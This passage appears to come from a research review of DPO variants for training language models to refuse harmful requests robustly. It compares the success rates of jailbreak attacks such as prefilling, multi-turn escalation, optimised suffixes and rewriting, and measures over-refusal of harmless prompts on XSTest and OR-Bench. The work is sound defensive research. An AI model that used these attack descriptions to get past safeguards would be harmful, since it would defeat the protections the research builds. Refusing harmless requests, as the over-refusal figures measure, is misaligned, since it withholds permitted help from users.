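Filtering produced more refusals than the SFT term did, even though the preferred responses still lost a lot of probability. Presumably most of that probability went to other refusals. A fall in the preferred responses' probability is therefore a warning sign, but a developer can't tell from it whether the model has become less safe.

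As expected, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. A much simpler filter that keeps only these pairs might therefore give most of the benefit. Keeping up to 15% of the triples worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. This makes sense because at least 70% of the pairs in the dataset contained two refusals.

The filtered dataset contained only about 18 triples, and the main comparison didn't include a random 5% sample of the data as a baseline. The experiment is good evidence that similar pairs cause harm, but weak evidence that CHES is the best way to find them.

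Scoring also takes computation. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports about 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs for CHES scoring on UltraFeedback. The paper argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes training on them differently. Its argument concerns general preference data, where a model may still learn something useful from the better of two similar answers, but there is much less to learn from two equally good refusals.

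An SFT term is easier to add. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained with such a term, and the probability of preferred responses mostly did not fall, but the paper did not test whether it would have fallen without the term.

### How the rejected response dominates the loss

Another cause of displacement, according to Cho and colleagues, is the logarithm in the loss. If the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1, raising the preferred response to 1 would alone widen the log-probability gap by only 0.92. Lowering the rejected response to 0.0001 widens the gap by 6.9, and pushing its probability closer to zero widens the gap without limit. Training can therefore keep improving the loss by making an already unlikely response even less likely.

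Adding an SFT term keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred response throughout training, but it can outweigh the DPO term. With a beta of 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, its gradient on the preferred response is at least ten times as large as DPO's. The DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT weight stays constant. In tests by Cho and colleagues on a half-billion-parameter model, this moved the model far from the reference model.

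Their remedy, Bounded DPO, limits how much training can gain by lowering the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces the current model's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y^-\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and a reference probability of 0.1, the mixture can't go below 0.05, so lowering the rejected response's probability widens the gap by at most 0.69. Any further widening has to come from raising the preferred response's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that if the dataset has one pair and the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. With $\lambda=0.5$, its log-probability can fall by no more than 0.69, compared with the average fall of 48 in Razin and colleagues' Llama model. The proof doesn't cover datasets with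 many pairs.

On IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, Bounded DPO scored 27.2 with a half-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.3 for DPO and 26.0 for DPO with an SFT term. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.3, 72.7 and 73.5, in the same order. These are small gains from single runs, and Cho and colleagues didn't test refusal. A bounded loss can't add information that a triple lacks. If both responses refuse, it may keep the preferred refusal from becoming less likely, but it doesn't teach the model what to avoid.

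### Learning the wrong difference

When the preferred and rejected responses are very different, DPO can lower the loss by using any consistent difference between them, even one unrelated to safety.

Suppose the preferred and rejected responses differ by 1 unit in compliance and by 3 units in writing style, because different models wrote them. In a simple linear model that starts with no preference, gradient descent learns a weight for each feature in proportion to its difference. Compliance then contributes $1\times1=1$ part of the margin and style contributes $3\times3=9$. If training stops at a scaled margin of 2.6, compliance accounts for only 0.26 of it. Only that 0.26 helps the trained model choose between a refusal and a compliant response when both are in its own style. If both training responses had been in the same style, compliance would have contributed the full 2.6.

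This would help explain why models did so badly in *More is Less* when GPT-4o's answers were easy to tell apart from their own, though unchecked labels could also explain it. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that their Index model became too ready to refuse after training on refusals written by people.

The clearest experiment on this problem comes from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 general prompts, and GPT-4-turbo improved each answer with as few changes as possible. The original answer was the rejected response and the revision was the preferred one. For comparison, a second dataset also used Llama's answers as the rejected responses, but GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred ones from scratch. In a third, GPT-4-turbo chose the better of two Llama answers. A fourth used answers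 from other models and UltraFeedback's existing judgements of them.

The table gives the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a test of general ability, for the best of 18 checkpoints. Token overlap is the share of all distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both responses. APO-zero is a loss that pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately:

| Preferred / rejected response | Token overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
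|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision / own answer | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better / worse of two own answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better / worse answer from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| New GPT-4-turbo answer / own answer | 24% | -5.00 | -1.70 |

With either loss, the model got worse when GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers. SFT on those answers alone raised the score by 2.45 points, so the harm seems to have come from contrasting them with Llama's answers, which differed in many irrelevant ways. The training curves for new answers and minimal revisions looked very similar, so a developer couldn't have detected the problem from them.

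The case for minimal revision is weaker with ordinary DPO. On this version of the test, on-policy pairs (pairs of the model's own answers) gave a much larger gain than revisions did. On a later version, the gains were almost equal (5.20 and 5.05 points). On-policy pairs are therefore a reasonable choice for developers who use DPO.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured general ability, not refusal, and their method doesn't transfer directly because no small edit turns a finished scam letter into a good refusal. A developer can still keep the author, language and tone the same across both responses and, to some extent, the length and format.

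Two safety papers from 2026 address parts of this idea, though neither tests minimal revision. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that pairs with unnatural refusals teach safety shortcuts. Its method chooses a preferred response that is safe, helpful and natural for the model, and uses the most harmful candidate as the rejected response. The two responses then differ greatly in safety, and the refusal should stay close to the model's usual style.

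*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, using pairs that each contained a refusal and a compliant answer. A model trained with SFT alone wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO lowered this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt. But DPO did not teach the model to write fluent Hausa, and the paper points out that DPO's loss doesn't reward fluency. The model learned the difference between refusing and complying from the pairs, which didn't contrast good writing with bad.

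### What should differ and what should match

The preferred and rejected responses should differ clearly in whether they comply with the request and as little as possible in everything else. If both are refusals, the model being trained has no useful difference to learn. A refusal and a compliant answer from two different models do differ in compliance, but also in several irrelevant ways.

The evidence that the two responses should differ clearly in compliance is stronger than the evidence that everything else should match. Razin and colleagues measured refusals directly and saw the same failure in two models. The evidence for matching comes mostly from tests of general ability, and some mismatched safety pairs have worked too, including Egida's and the gold pairs, whose responses came from many different models. Matching the author and style is therefore sensible when it's easy, but a developer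 shouldn't keep a pair of two refusals just because they match.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* requires a gap in safety scores between the preferred and rejected responses, but both could still be refusals. Checking directly whether each response carries out the request would identify such pairs.

### Choosing a rejected response step by step

Suppose the prompt asks for a five-star review of the user's own café, written as if by a customer. The preferred response is the model's own refusal. It has 50 tokens, explains that a fake review would mislead people, and offers to help the user ask real customers for reviews. There are four candidates for the rejected response, with invented measurements:

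| Candidate | Does it write the review? | Tokens | Average log-probability per token | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second refusal from the model | No | 45 | -0.6 | 0.4 |
| A vague answer about what makes a good review | Partly | 60 | -0.9 | -1.2 |
| Another model's review | Yes | 150 | -2.4 | -4.1 |
| The model's own review | Yes | 70 | -0.7 | -3.5 |

A developer could choose between them as follows:

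1. Sample several answers from the model, and use a system prompt to get a refusal if necessary. This step has experimental support, since models trained on pairs of their own answers had the lowest ASR in *More is Less*.
2. Check whether each candidate carries out the request, and remove the second refusal. Razin and colleagues' experiments support this step directly. SafeDPO treats such pairs differently too. According to *BSO* (2026), it adds an extra margin to the loss only when one response is safe and the other is unsafe.
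3. Remove the vague answer. This is an inference. A judge could reasonably label it either way, and rejecting it might discourage the model from giving harmless general advice without making it less likely to write the fake review.
4. Choose the model's own review over the other model's. This is also mostly an inference, because it rests on the model being much more likely to write its own version.
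5. Compare the length and format of the two responses. The model's own review is 1.4 times as long as the refusal, which is within the limit of 1.5 used for LLM-jp-4. The other model's review is 3 times as long. The exact limit is a judgement call, and matching average length barely helped in *More is Less*.
6. Once every prompt has a triple, compute the length-normalised CHES scores and remove the highest. Experiments support this step, but only on small datasets. The score shouldn't decide between the two reviews, because it measures similarity and can't tell a difference in compliance from a difference in style. Here it would favour the other model's review.
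7. After training, have the model answer new harmful and harmless prompts, and count its refusals on both. Experiments strongly support this step, because a lower loss can accompany fewer refusals. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a method for selecting safety triples, uses XSTest to check refusals of harmless prompts.

If none of the candidates complies, the developer should sample more answers or leave the prompt out. Using a second refusal as the rejected response would recreate the pairs that made Llama and Gemma less safe.

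Even pairs chosen by the steps above may not be enough. The attempt in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that left the model refusing no new harmful prompts used such pairs. Each contrasted a good refusal with harmful compliance that the developers had observed from the model itself.

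## Can a different loss make the refusals more robust?

Changing the loss can make refusals somewhat harder to bypass, but changing the training data has helped more. In the most informative experiment, a model trained with SFT on refusals that interrupt an unsafe answer resisted one common attack better than a model trained with DPO. A redesigned loss improved only slightly on that SFT. Most of the other new losses address different defects of DPO, and one of them has no reported jailbreak tests.

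### When the push towards refusal fades

In DPO, the gradient weight shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, consider this a defect in safety training. With their beta of 0.5, widening the gap from 0 to 10 cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.007. Because the weight depends only on the gap, DPO can stop reinforcing a refusal that the model still rarely gives. They also object that responses outside the triple can gain probability at the refusal's expense.

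Their alternative is dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), which trains on the two responses separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,\,y^-_{<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The part before the fraction $2/\beta$ is the SFT loss on the refusal when it follows the opening of a harmful answer. The opening has a random length in each example. Qi and colleagues used the same kind of data in their remedy for shallow alignment.

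The rest of the formula is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model. Leaving the supplied opening aside, one update moves the model's weights along

$$g^+-v\,g^-,\qquad v=2\,\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the same directions as in DPO. (The gradient printed in the paper leaves out the 2.) The factor $v$ starts at 1 and drops to 0.24 once the log-probability of the harmful answer has fallen by 4. This brake matters, because lowering the harmful answers without it badly damaged general ability. The refusal keeps a weight of 1 throughout. As $v$ falls, the update also begins to lower the logits of all responses slightly, which should limit how much the ones outside the triple can gain.

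Ordinary SFT already gives the preferred response a constant weight, so this critique is mostly an argument for including an SFT term. The experiments don't compare DOOR with DPO plus an SFT term on the refusals, which is the remedy Razin and colleagues tested. That comparison would show whether separating the two responses adds anything.

A second version, W-DOOR, gives each token of the refusal its own weight in the SFT term:

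$$\omega_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a model that already refuses well. The researchers used a DPO-trained model for this, so W-DOOR partly depends on the method it is meant to replace. They set $\tau$ to 5. If the DPO-trained model makes "cannot" 32 times as likely as the reference model does, it gets a weight of 2, while a token that is equally likely under both models gets a weight of 1. The extra weight goes to words that turn an answer from complying to refusing.

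### Testing DOOR against DPO and SFT

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 400 harmful prompts. The original model wrote the refusals, a copy that they had made compliant wrote the harmful answers, and they checked every pair by hand. They also trained on 400 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. The table gives ASR for the Llama model:

| Method | Prefilling | Multi-turn | Optimised suffix | Optimised readable prompt |
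|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 52.1% | 30.7% | 19.8% |
| SFT with unsafe openings | 7.1% | 51.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 21.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

SFT did much better than DPO against prefilling, where the attacker supplies the opening of the answer. The paper doesn't state whether this DPO model also trained on unsafe openings. In a separate test, training on them helped both methods, but it helped DPO less than SFT. DPO also made refusals after a harmful opening less likely than they were in the original model, so likelihood displacement could plausibly explain the difference.

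Most of the improvement on prefilling came from SFT on the right examples, which cut the ASR from 54.7% to 7.1%. Adding the NPO penalty (DOOR) lowered it to 5.5%, and adding token weights as well (W-DOOR) lowered it to 3.4%. The penalty helped more against optimised suffixes, where DOOR reduced the ASR from 14.3% with SFT to 9.3% and the token weights gave no further reduction. The order on prefilling was the same for Gemma, with an ASR of 6.0% for DPO, 1.0% for SFT and 0.5% for W-DOOR.

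None of these losses made Llama much more robust in multi-turn conversations, where an attacker moves gradually from innocent questions to a harmful one. W-DOOR's gain over the original Llama model was seven conversations out of 94. Gemma improved more, with the attack success rate falling from 55.4% to 34.7%. The researchers suggest the results were weak partly because the training data contained only single requests.

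The multi-turn test also shows how much the results depend on the judge. The researchers kept only conversations that the attack software rated as successful against the original Llama, but their own judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the model unsafe in only 49 of the 94.

Representation rerouting, which changes a model's internal representations to block harmful output, beat W-DOOR on three of the four attacks. It may have had an advantage on the two optimised attacks because its training data was modelled on HarmBench, the source of those test prompts. That wouldn't explain its much better multi-turn result, so a developer choosing a defence should consider methods outside preference training too.

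The over-refusal results are harder to interpret. The original Llama model refused 40.9% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 39.6% for SFT, 44.0% for W-DOOR and 45.6% for DPO. But the paper describes the test as 350 safe queries, and XSTest contains only 250 safe prompts. If some of the others were harmful, some of the refusals could be correct. W-DOOR still refused more often than SFT, which is a reason for caution, and the researchers suspect that heavy emphasis on refusal words contributes to over-refusal.

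Decoupled refusal training, which Yuan and others (a different group from the OpenAI team) published in 2024, also teaches a model to switch to a refusal at any point in an unsafe answer. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an improvement to SFT, and it resembles the SFT half of DOOR, without a separate penalty on the harmful answer. Safe Unlearning, also from 2024, combined SFT on safe responses with such a penalty but didn't train on unsafe openings. DOOR uses both the openings and the penalty, and its table suggests that the openings matter more against prefilling and the penalty more against optimised suffixes.

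### Using safety labels to reorder the pairs

SafeDPO corrects triples in which people have preferred the harmful answer. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, start from the goal of making responses as helpful as possible on the condition that every response is safe. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, pursues this goal with a reward model for helpfulness, a cost model for harm and reinforcement learning. SafeDPO needs neither model, only a safety label on each response:

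| Originally preferred | Originally rejected | Treatment in SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the order and add an offset |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the responses and add an offset |
| Safe | Safe | Keep the order, with no offset |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard the triple |

If $m$ is the scaled margin from DPO, the loss on a triple is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\Delta\,(h^--h^+)\big)$$

where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and $\Delta$ is the size of the offset. The offset makes training demand a wider margin when the two responses differ in safety. At a scaled margin of 2.6, the gradient weight in DPO is 0.069. With an offset of 2, it would be 0.354, so the triple would push about five times as hard.

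Kim and colleagues show theoretically that the offset doesn't change which model is optimal. It can still matter in practice, because training normally stops long before the optimum. But pushing harder on the same difference does nothing to prevent likelihood displacement.

SafeDPO's rule for two safe responses is also a weakness. If both responses to a harmful prompt are refusals, SafeDPO trains on them as an ordinary DPO triple. Such pairs made models refuse less often in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so a developer using SafeDPO would still need to remove them.

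### Balancing how well the model understands each response

Balanced DPO starts from the idea that a model may find one response in a pair much more predictable than the other and overfit to it. Zhao and colleagues, a team at Beihang University unrelated to DOOR, measure this with an estimate of mutual information, which here means how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the response:

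$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x)$$

$H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token when it generates text without the prompt, and $H(y\mid x)$ is the same average with the prompt. Strictly, mutual information is an average over many prompts and responses, so a value for one response is only a rough proxy for understanding.

Balanced DPO then multiplies the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses by separate factors:

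$$\lambda^+=\frac{2\,I(x,y^-)^\alpha}{I(x,y^+)^\alpha+I(x,y^-)^\alpha},\qquad \lambda^-=\frac{2\,I(x,y^+)^\alpha}{I(x,y^+)^\alpha+I(x,y^-)^\alpha}$$

Suppose the refusal has a value of 2 and the harmful answer a value of 1. With $\alpha = 1.5$, as in the paper, the factors are 0.52 for the refusal and 1.48 for the harmful answer. Training therefore raises the refusal less strongly and lowers the harmful answer more strongly. A further scaling factor keeps the overall gradient weight the same as in DPO.

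To test whether imbalance causes harm, the researchers split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs at the median difference in mutual information and ran ordinary DPO on each half. Training on the less balanced half produced larger reward margins but a less safe model. When Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was trained on the more balanced half, its rate of safe answers was 1.28 percentage points higher on StrongREJECT and 4 points higher on the unsafe XSTest prompts. The XSTest difference is only eight prompts out of 200, so this is modest evidence.

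The full method produced larger gains. The table converts the paper's safety scores to ASR. Plain requests come from StrongREJECT, and in the rewriting attack another model revises each request repeatedly:

| Model and training | Plain requests | Optimised suffix | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, original | 19.5% | 2.6% | 42% |
| DPO | 16.0% | 6.5% | 24% |
| SafeDPO | 13.5% | 9.1% | 32% |
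| Balanced DPO | 8.0% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, original | 52.9% | 23.0% | 68% |
| DPO | 29.7% | 34.8% | 28% |
| SafeDPO | 27.8% | 53.3% | 22% |
| Balanced DPO | 26.5% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5, original | 32.5% | 24.7% | 56% |
| DPO | 21.2% | 9.5% | 44% |
| SafeDPO | 19.5% | 20.8% | 48% |
| Balanced DPO | 14.4% | 9.1% | 42% |

DPO and SafeDPO made the Qwen and Mistral models more vulnerable to optimised suffixes, although they reduced unsafe answers to plain requests. Balanced DPO avoided this increase in vulnerability. Its advantage over DPO on the rewriting attack was small, ranging from one request out of 50 for Vicuna to four for Mistral.

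It isn't clear that balancing explains the improvement. On the Qwen model, 84.0% of StrongREJECT answers were safe with DPO alone. Adding only the balancing factors raised this to 85.3%, adding only the scaling factor raised it to 86.6%, and adding both raised it to 92.0%. The researchers also chose $\alpha$ by comparing results on StrongREJECT, so this benchmark probably overstates how well the method works. None of their tests measured refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, so some of the extra safety may have come with over-refusal.

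Balanced DPO and DOOR treat refusals in nearly opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues found that on harmful prompts, models usually have higher mutual information with the refusal than with the unsafe answer. In those cases, Balanced DPO weakens the push towards the refusal, while DOOR keeps it at full strength. Both methods beat DPO in their own tests, but no experiment has compared them on the same data. The factors in Balanced DPO could make displacement worse on such prompts, because lowering the probability of the harmful answer reduces the loss more than raising the probability of the refusal. Tracking the probability of refusals during training would test this.

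### Separate weights for reasoning and answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and DPO treats the reasoning and the answer as one response. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training should improve the reasoning, because current refusals depend on surface patterns rather than understanding why a request is harmful.

They tested this argument in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and other chat models:

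1. They trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each attention head. One set of probes distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones, and another distinguished true answers to reasoning questions from false ones.
2. The safety probes were almost 100% accurate in every layer. The reasoning probes stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, for the first 11 layers and passed 60% only in later ones.
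3. From the first 11 layers, the researchers selected the tenth of attention heads with the most accurate reasoning probes and disabled them by setting their weights to zero.
4. They trained and tested the probes again. Accuracy on reasoning fell to about 50%, while accuracy on safety stayed near 100%.

This shows that the models could still distinguish safe from unsafe text without those heads. By itself, it doesn't show how the models decide to refuse, because a probe measures what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. Hu and colleagues report that tests of the models' actual answers led to the same conclusion. Disabling the same number of random heads would be a useful control. The choice of heads also favours the expected result, because the researchers picked them for their role in reasoning and the models had little reasoning accuracy to lose.

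Their remedy begins with SFT on examples that reason about a request before answering it. After this stage, about 15% of the remaining failures had a mismatch, with sound reasoning before an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning before a safe one. To correct these cases, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole. Two responses form a pair if their overall scores differ enough. The loss is then

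$$\mathcal{L}=w_{\text{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\text{reasoning}}+w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}$$

Each DPO loss covers one part of the response, either the reasoning or the answer, and is weighted by that part's share of the total difference in harmfulness between the preferred and rejected responses. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the answers by 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If the preferred response has a much safer answer but slightly more harmful reasoning, the reasoning gets a negative weight, which pushes the model towards the rejected response's reasoning.

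The tests used plain requests from SORRY-Bench and 20 jailbreaks, which included persuasion, changes of writing style, encoded text and other languages. The table gives average ASR:

| Model | Safety SFT | Safety SFT, then DPO | Reasoning safety SFT | Reasoning safety SFT, then Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
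| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

Ordinary DPO cut the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B from 9.2% to 1.0%, which left Alignment-Weighted DPO little to improve. The new method's clearest advantage was on requests in other languages, where its ASR was 4.1% on Llama-2 and 1.7% on Mistral, compared with 26.4% and 13.4% for DPO. But this advantage may be due to reasoning, because the DPO models hadn't learned to reason first. Hu and colleagues tested the weights more directly by comparing the two losses on the same data with Llama-3.1-8B, and found the weighted version better on both safety and general knowledge.

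The main example of DPO harming general ability is doubtful. Mistral's reported accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.3% to 41.5%, but the average and its spread are identical to the values for DPO on Llama-2, which looks like a copying error.

The paper also tested whether models could train on another model's pairs. When the other three models trained on pairs written by Llama-2-7B instead of their own, average ASR rose from 0.6% to 1.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.8% to 1.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.9% to 3.1% for Mistral. The borrowed pairs still worked well, but each model did better with its own responses, as in *More is Less*. Llama-2-7B wrote both responses in each borrowed pair, so the preferred and rejected responses did not differ in authorship.

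### Losses with a stopping point

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives training the stopping point that DPO lacks by setting a target for the gap. If $d$ is the change in the log-probability gap since the start of training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(d-\frac{1}{2\kappa}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\kappa$ at 0.1, the target is 5. A triple whose gap has widened by 26 would have a large loss, and training would narrow the gap again. This limits overfitting to the preference data, but the IPO loss still depends only on the gap between the responses, so it doesn't rule out displacement.

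Suan, which Cherednichenko and Klypa published in September 2026, also limits how far each response moves. They designed its gradients directly instead of deriving them from RLHF. The resulting loss has a preference term and a term that keeps the model near the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_P=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)+\tau\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

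The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_P+\beta\mathcal{L}_R$, with $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The preference term uses the current gap between the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer, while DPO uses the change in that gap. If the refusal's log-probability is already 5 higher, the triple starts with a gradient weight of 0.002, compared with 0.5 in DPO. Prompts that the model already seems to refuse therefore have little effect on training in Suan, which should reduce over-refusal.

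The other term penalises each response for moving in either direction. It can therefore distinguish the two endings of the worked DPO example, which had the same DPO loss. $\mathcal{L}_R$ is 11.6 when the refusal becomes more likely and 16.6 when it becomes less likely, so Suan favours the better ending.

Suan wouldn't normally reach either ending. Its pull towards the reference model is at most half of beta, or 0.05, on each response. Once both responses have moved well away from their starting values, this pull balances the preference term at a gap of about 1.9, where the refusal is about seven times as likely as the harmful answer.

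This design may work poorly when the two responses differ greatly in length. Suppose a short refusal has a log-probability of -60 and a long scam letter has one of -200. The gap is already 140, so Suan would hardly train on the triple. Yet the model might still usually comply, because it could write a great many different letters. DPO avoids this by starting every triple at a margin of zero. Cherednichenko and Klypa don't test whether length affects their method.

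They compared the losses on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT on general instructions, then one pass of preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives simple averages of the results in the paper's appendix. ASR covers four sets of harmful requests, and quality covers three sets of general instructions that a judge model scored from 1 to 5:

| Method | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard | Quality | MMLU |
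|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 | 57.7% |

DPO was safer than Suan by this measure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. But Suan produced most of the reduction in ASR with far less over-refusal and no loss of answer quality. IPO refused harmless prompts as rarely as Suan did, but models trained with it gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of harmful requests. SafeDPO had the lowest ASR, but its answers were often too poor for that figure to mean much.

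Cherednichenko and Klypa also tracked displacement while training Gemma-2. The preferred responses became much less likely under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan kept them close to their original probability. They plot these results without giving exact values and don't include IPO. The result fits Suan's design, but one model isn't enough to establish that displacement caused the over-refusal.

Suan's results could partly reflect better tuning. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose $\tau$ by testing five values on AlpacaEval, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, which are also among the final benchmarks, while the other losses used default settings. More importantly for robustness, they used only plain harmful requests and left jailbreaks to future work. Suan may therefore offer a better balance between safety and helpfulness, but its resistance to attack is unknown.

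### How comparable are the results?

All of these teams tested their own methods, and none of them compared DOOR, Balanced DPO, Alignment-Weighted DPO and Suan with each other. Their tests also cover different risks:

| Method | Largest model | Jailbreaks in the main tests | Test of over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOOR and W-DOOR | 8 billion parameters | Prefilling, multi-turn and two optimised attacks | XSTest, with an unclear set of prompts |
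| Balanced DPO | 7 billion | Optimised suffix and rewriting | None |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | 8 billion | 20 attacks, including persuasion, encoding and other languages | None in the main results |
| Suan | 12 billion | None | XSTest and OR-Bench |

SafeDPO is the exception, since two other teams used it as a baseline. In the Suan tests by Cherednichenko and Klypa, it damaged answer quality and lowered average MMLU accuracy by 9 points compared with SFT. In the Balanced DPO tests, it left general ability almost unchanged but made two of three models more vulnerable to optimised suffixes. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained adapters on base models that had only just been through SFT, at a learning rate of 0.0002, while the Balanced DPO team used finished chat models and rates of 0.000003 to 0.000005. The harm a loss appears to do can therefore depend on how a developer applies it.

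Hu and colleagues provide the best measure of how much training settings matter. On Llama-3.2-3B, replacing DPO and its plain SFT stage with their full method lowered the average ASR from 1.0% to 0.6%. Raising their method's learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.000005 increased the ASR from 0.6% to 6.9% and cut MMLU accuracy from 48.5% to 26.1%, which is close to guessing. Lowering the rate to 0.0000001 also raised the ASR, to 6.7%. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore affect the ASR more than the choice between two losses, and a new loss may appear better only because its developers tuned it more carefully.

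Most of the attacks were also fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues created the optimised and multi-turn attacks against the original models and reused them on every trained model, so none of these attacks were adapted to W-DOOR. The rewriting attack in the Balanced DPO tests is a harder test because it revises its requests over up to 20 rounds, and it still succeeded on 20% to 42% of requests after training with the new loss.

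For a developer who already has preference triples, the most promising first step is to train on refusals that follow an unsafe opening, because this needs no new loss and had the largest measured effect on prefilling. A new loss is then worth adopting if it beats both SFT and DPO on attacks aimed at the trained models and on harmless prompts that look harmful. The comparison needs to use the same training examples for all three methods and a separate search for each one's best learning rate.
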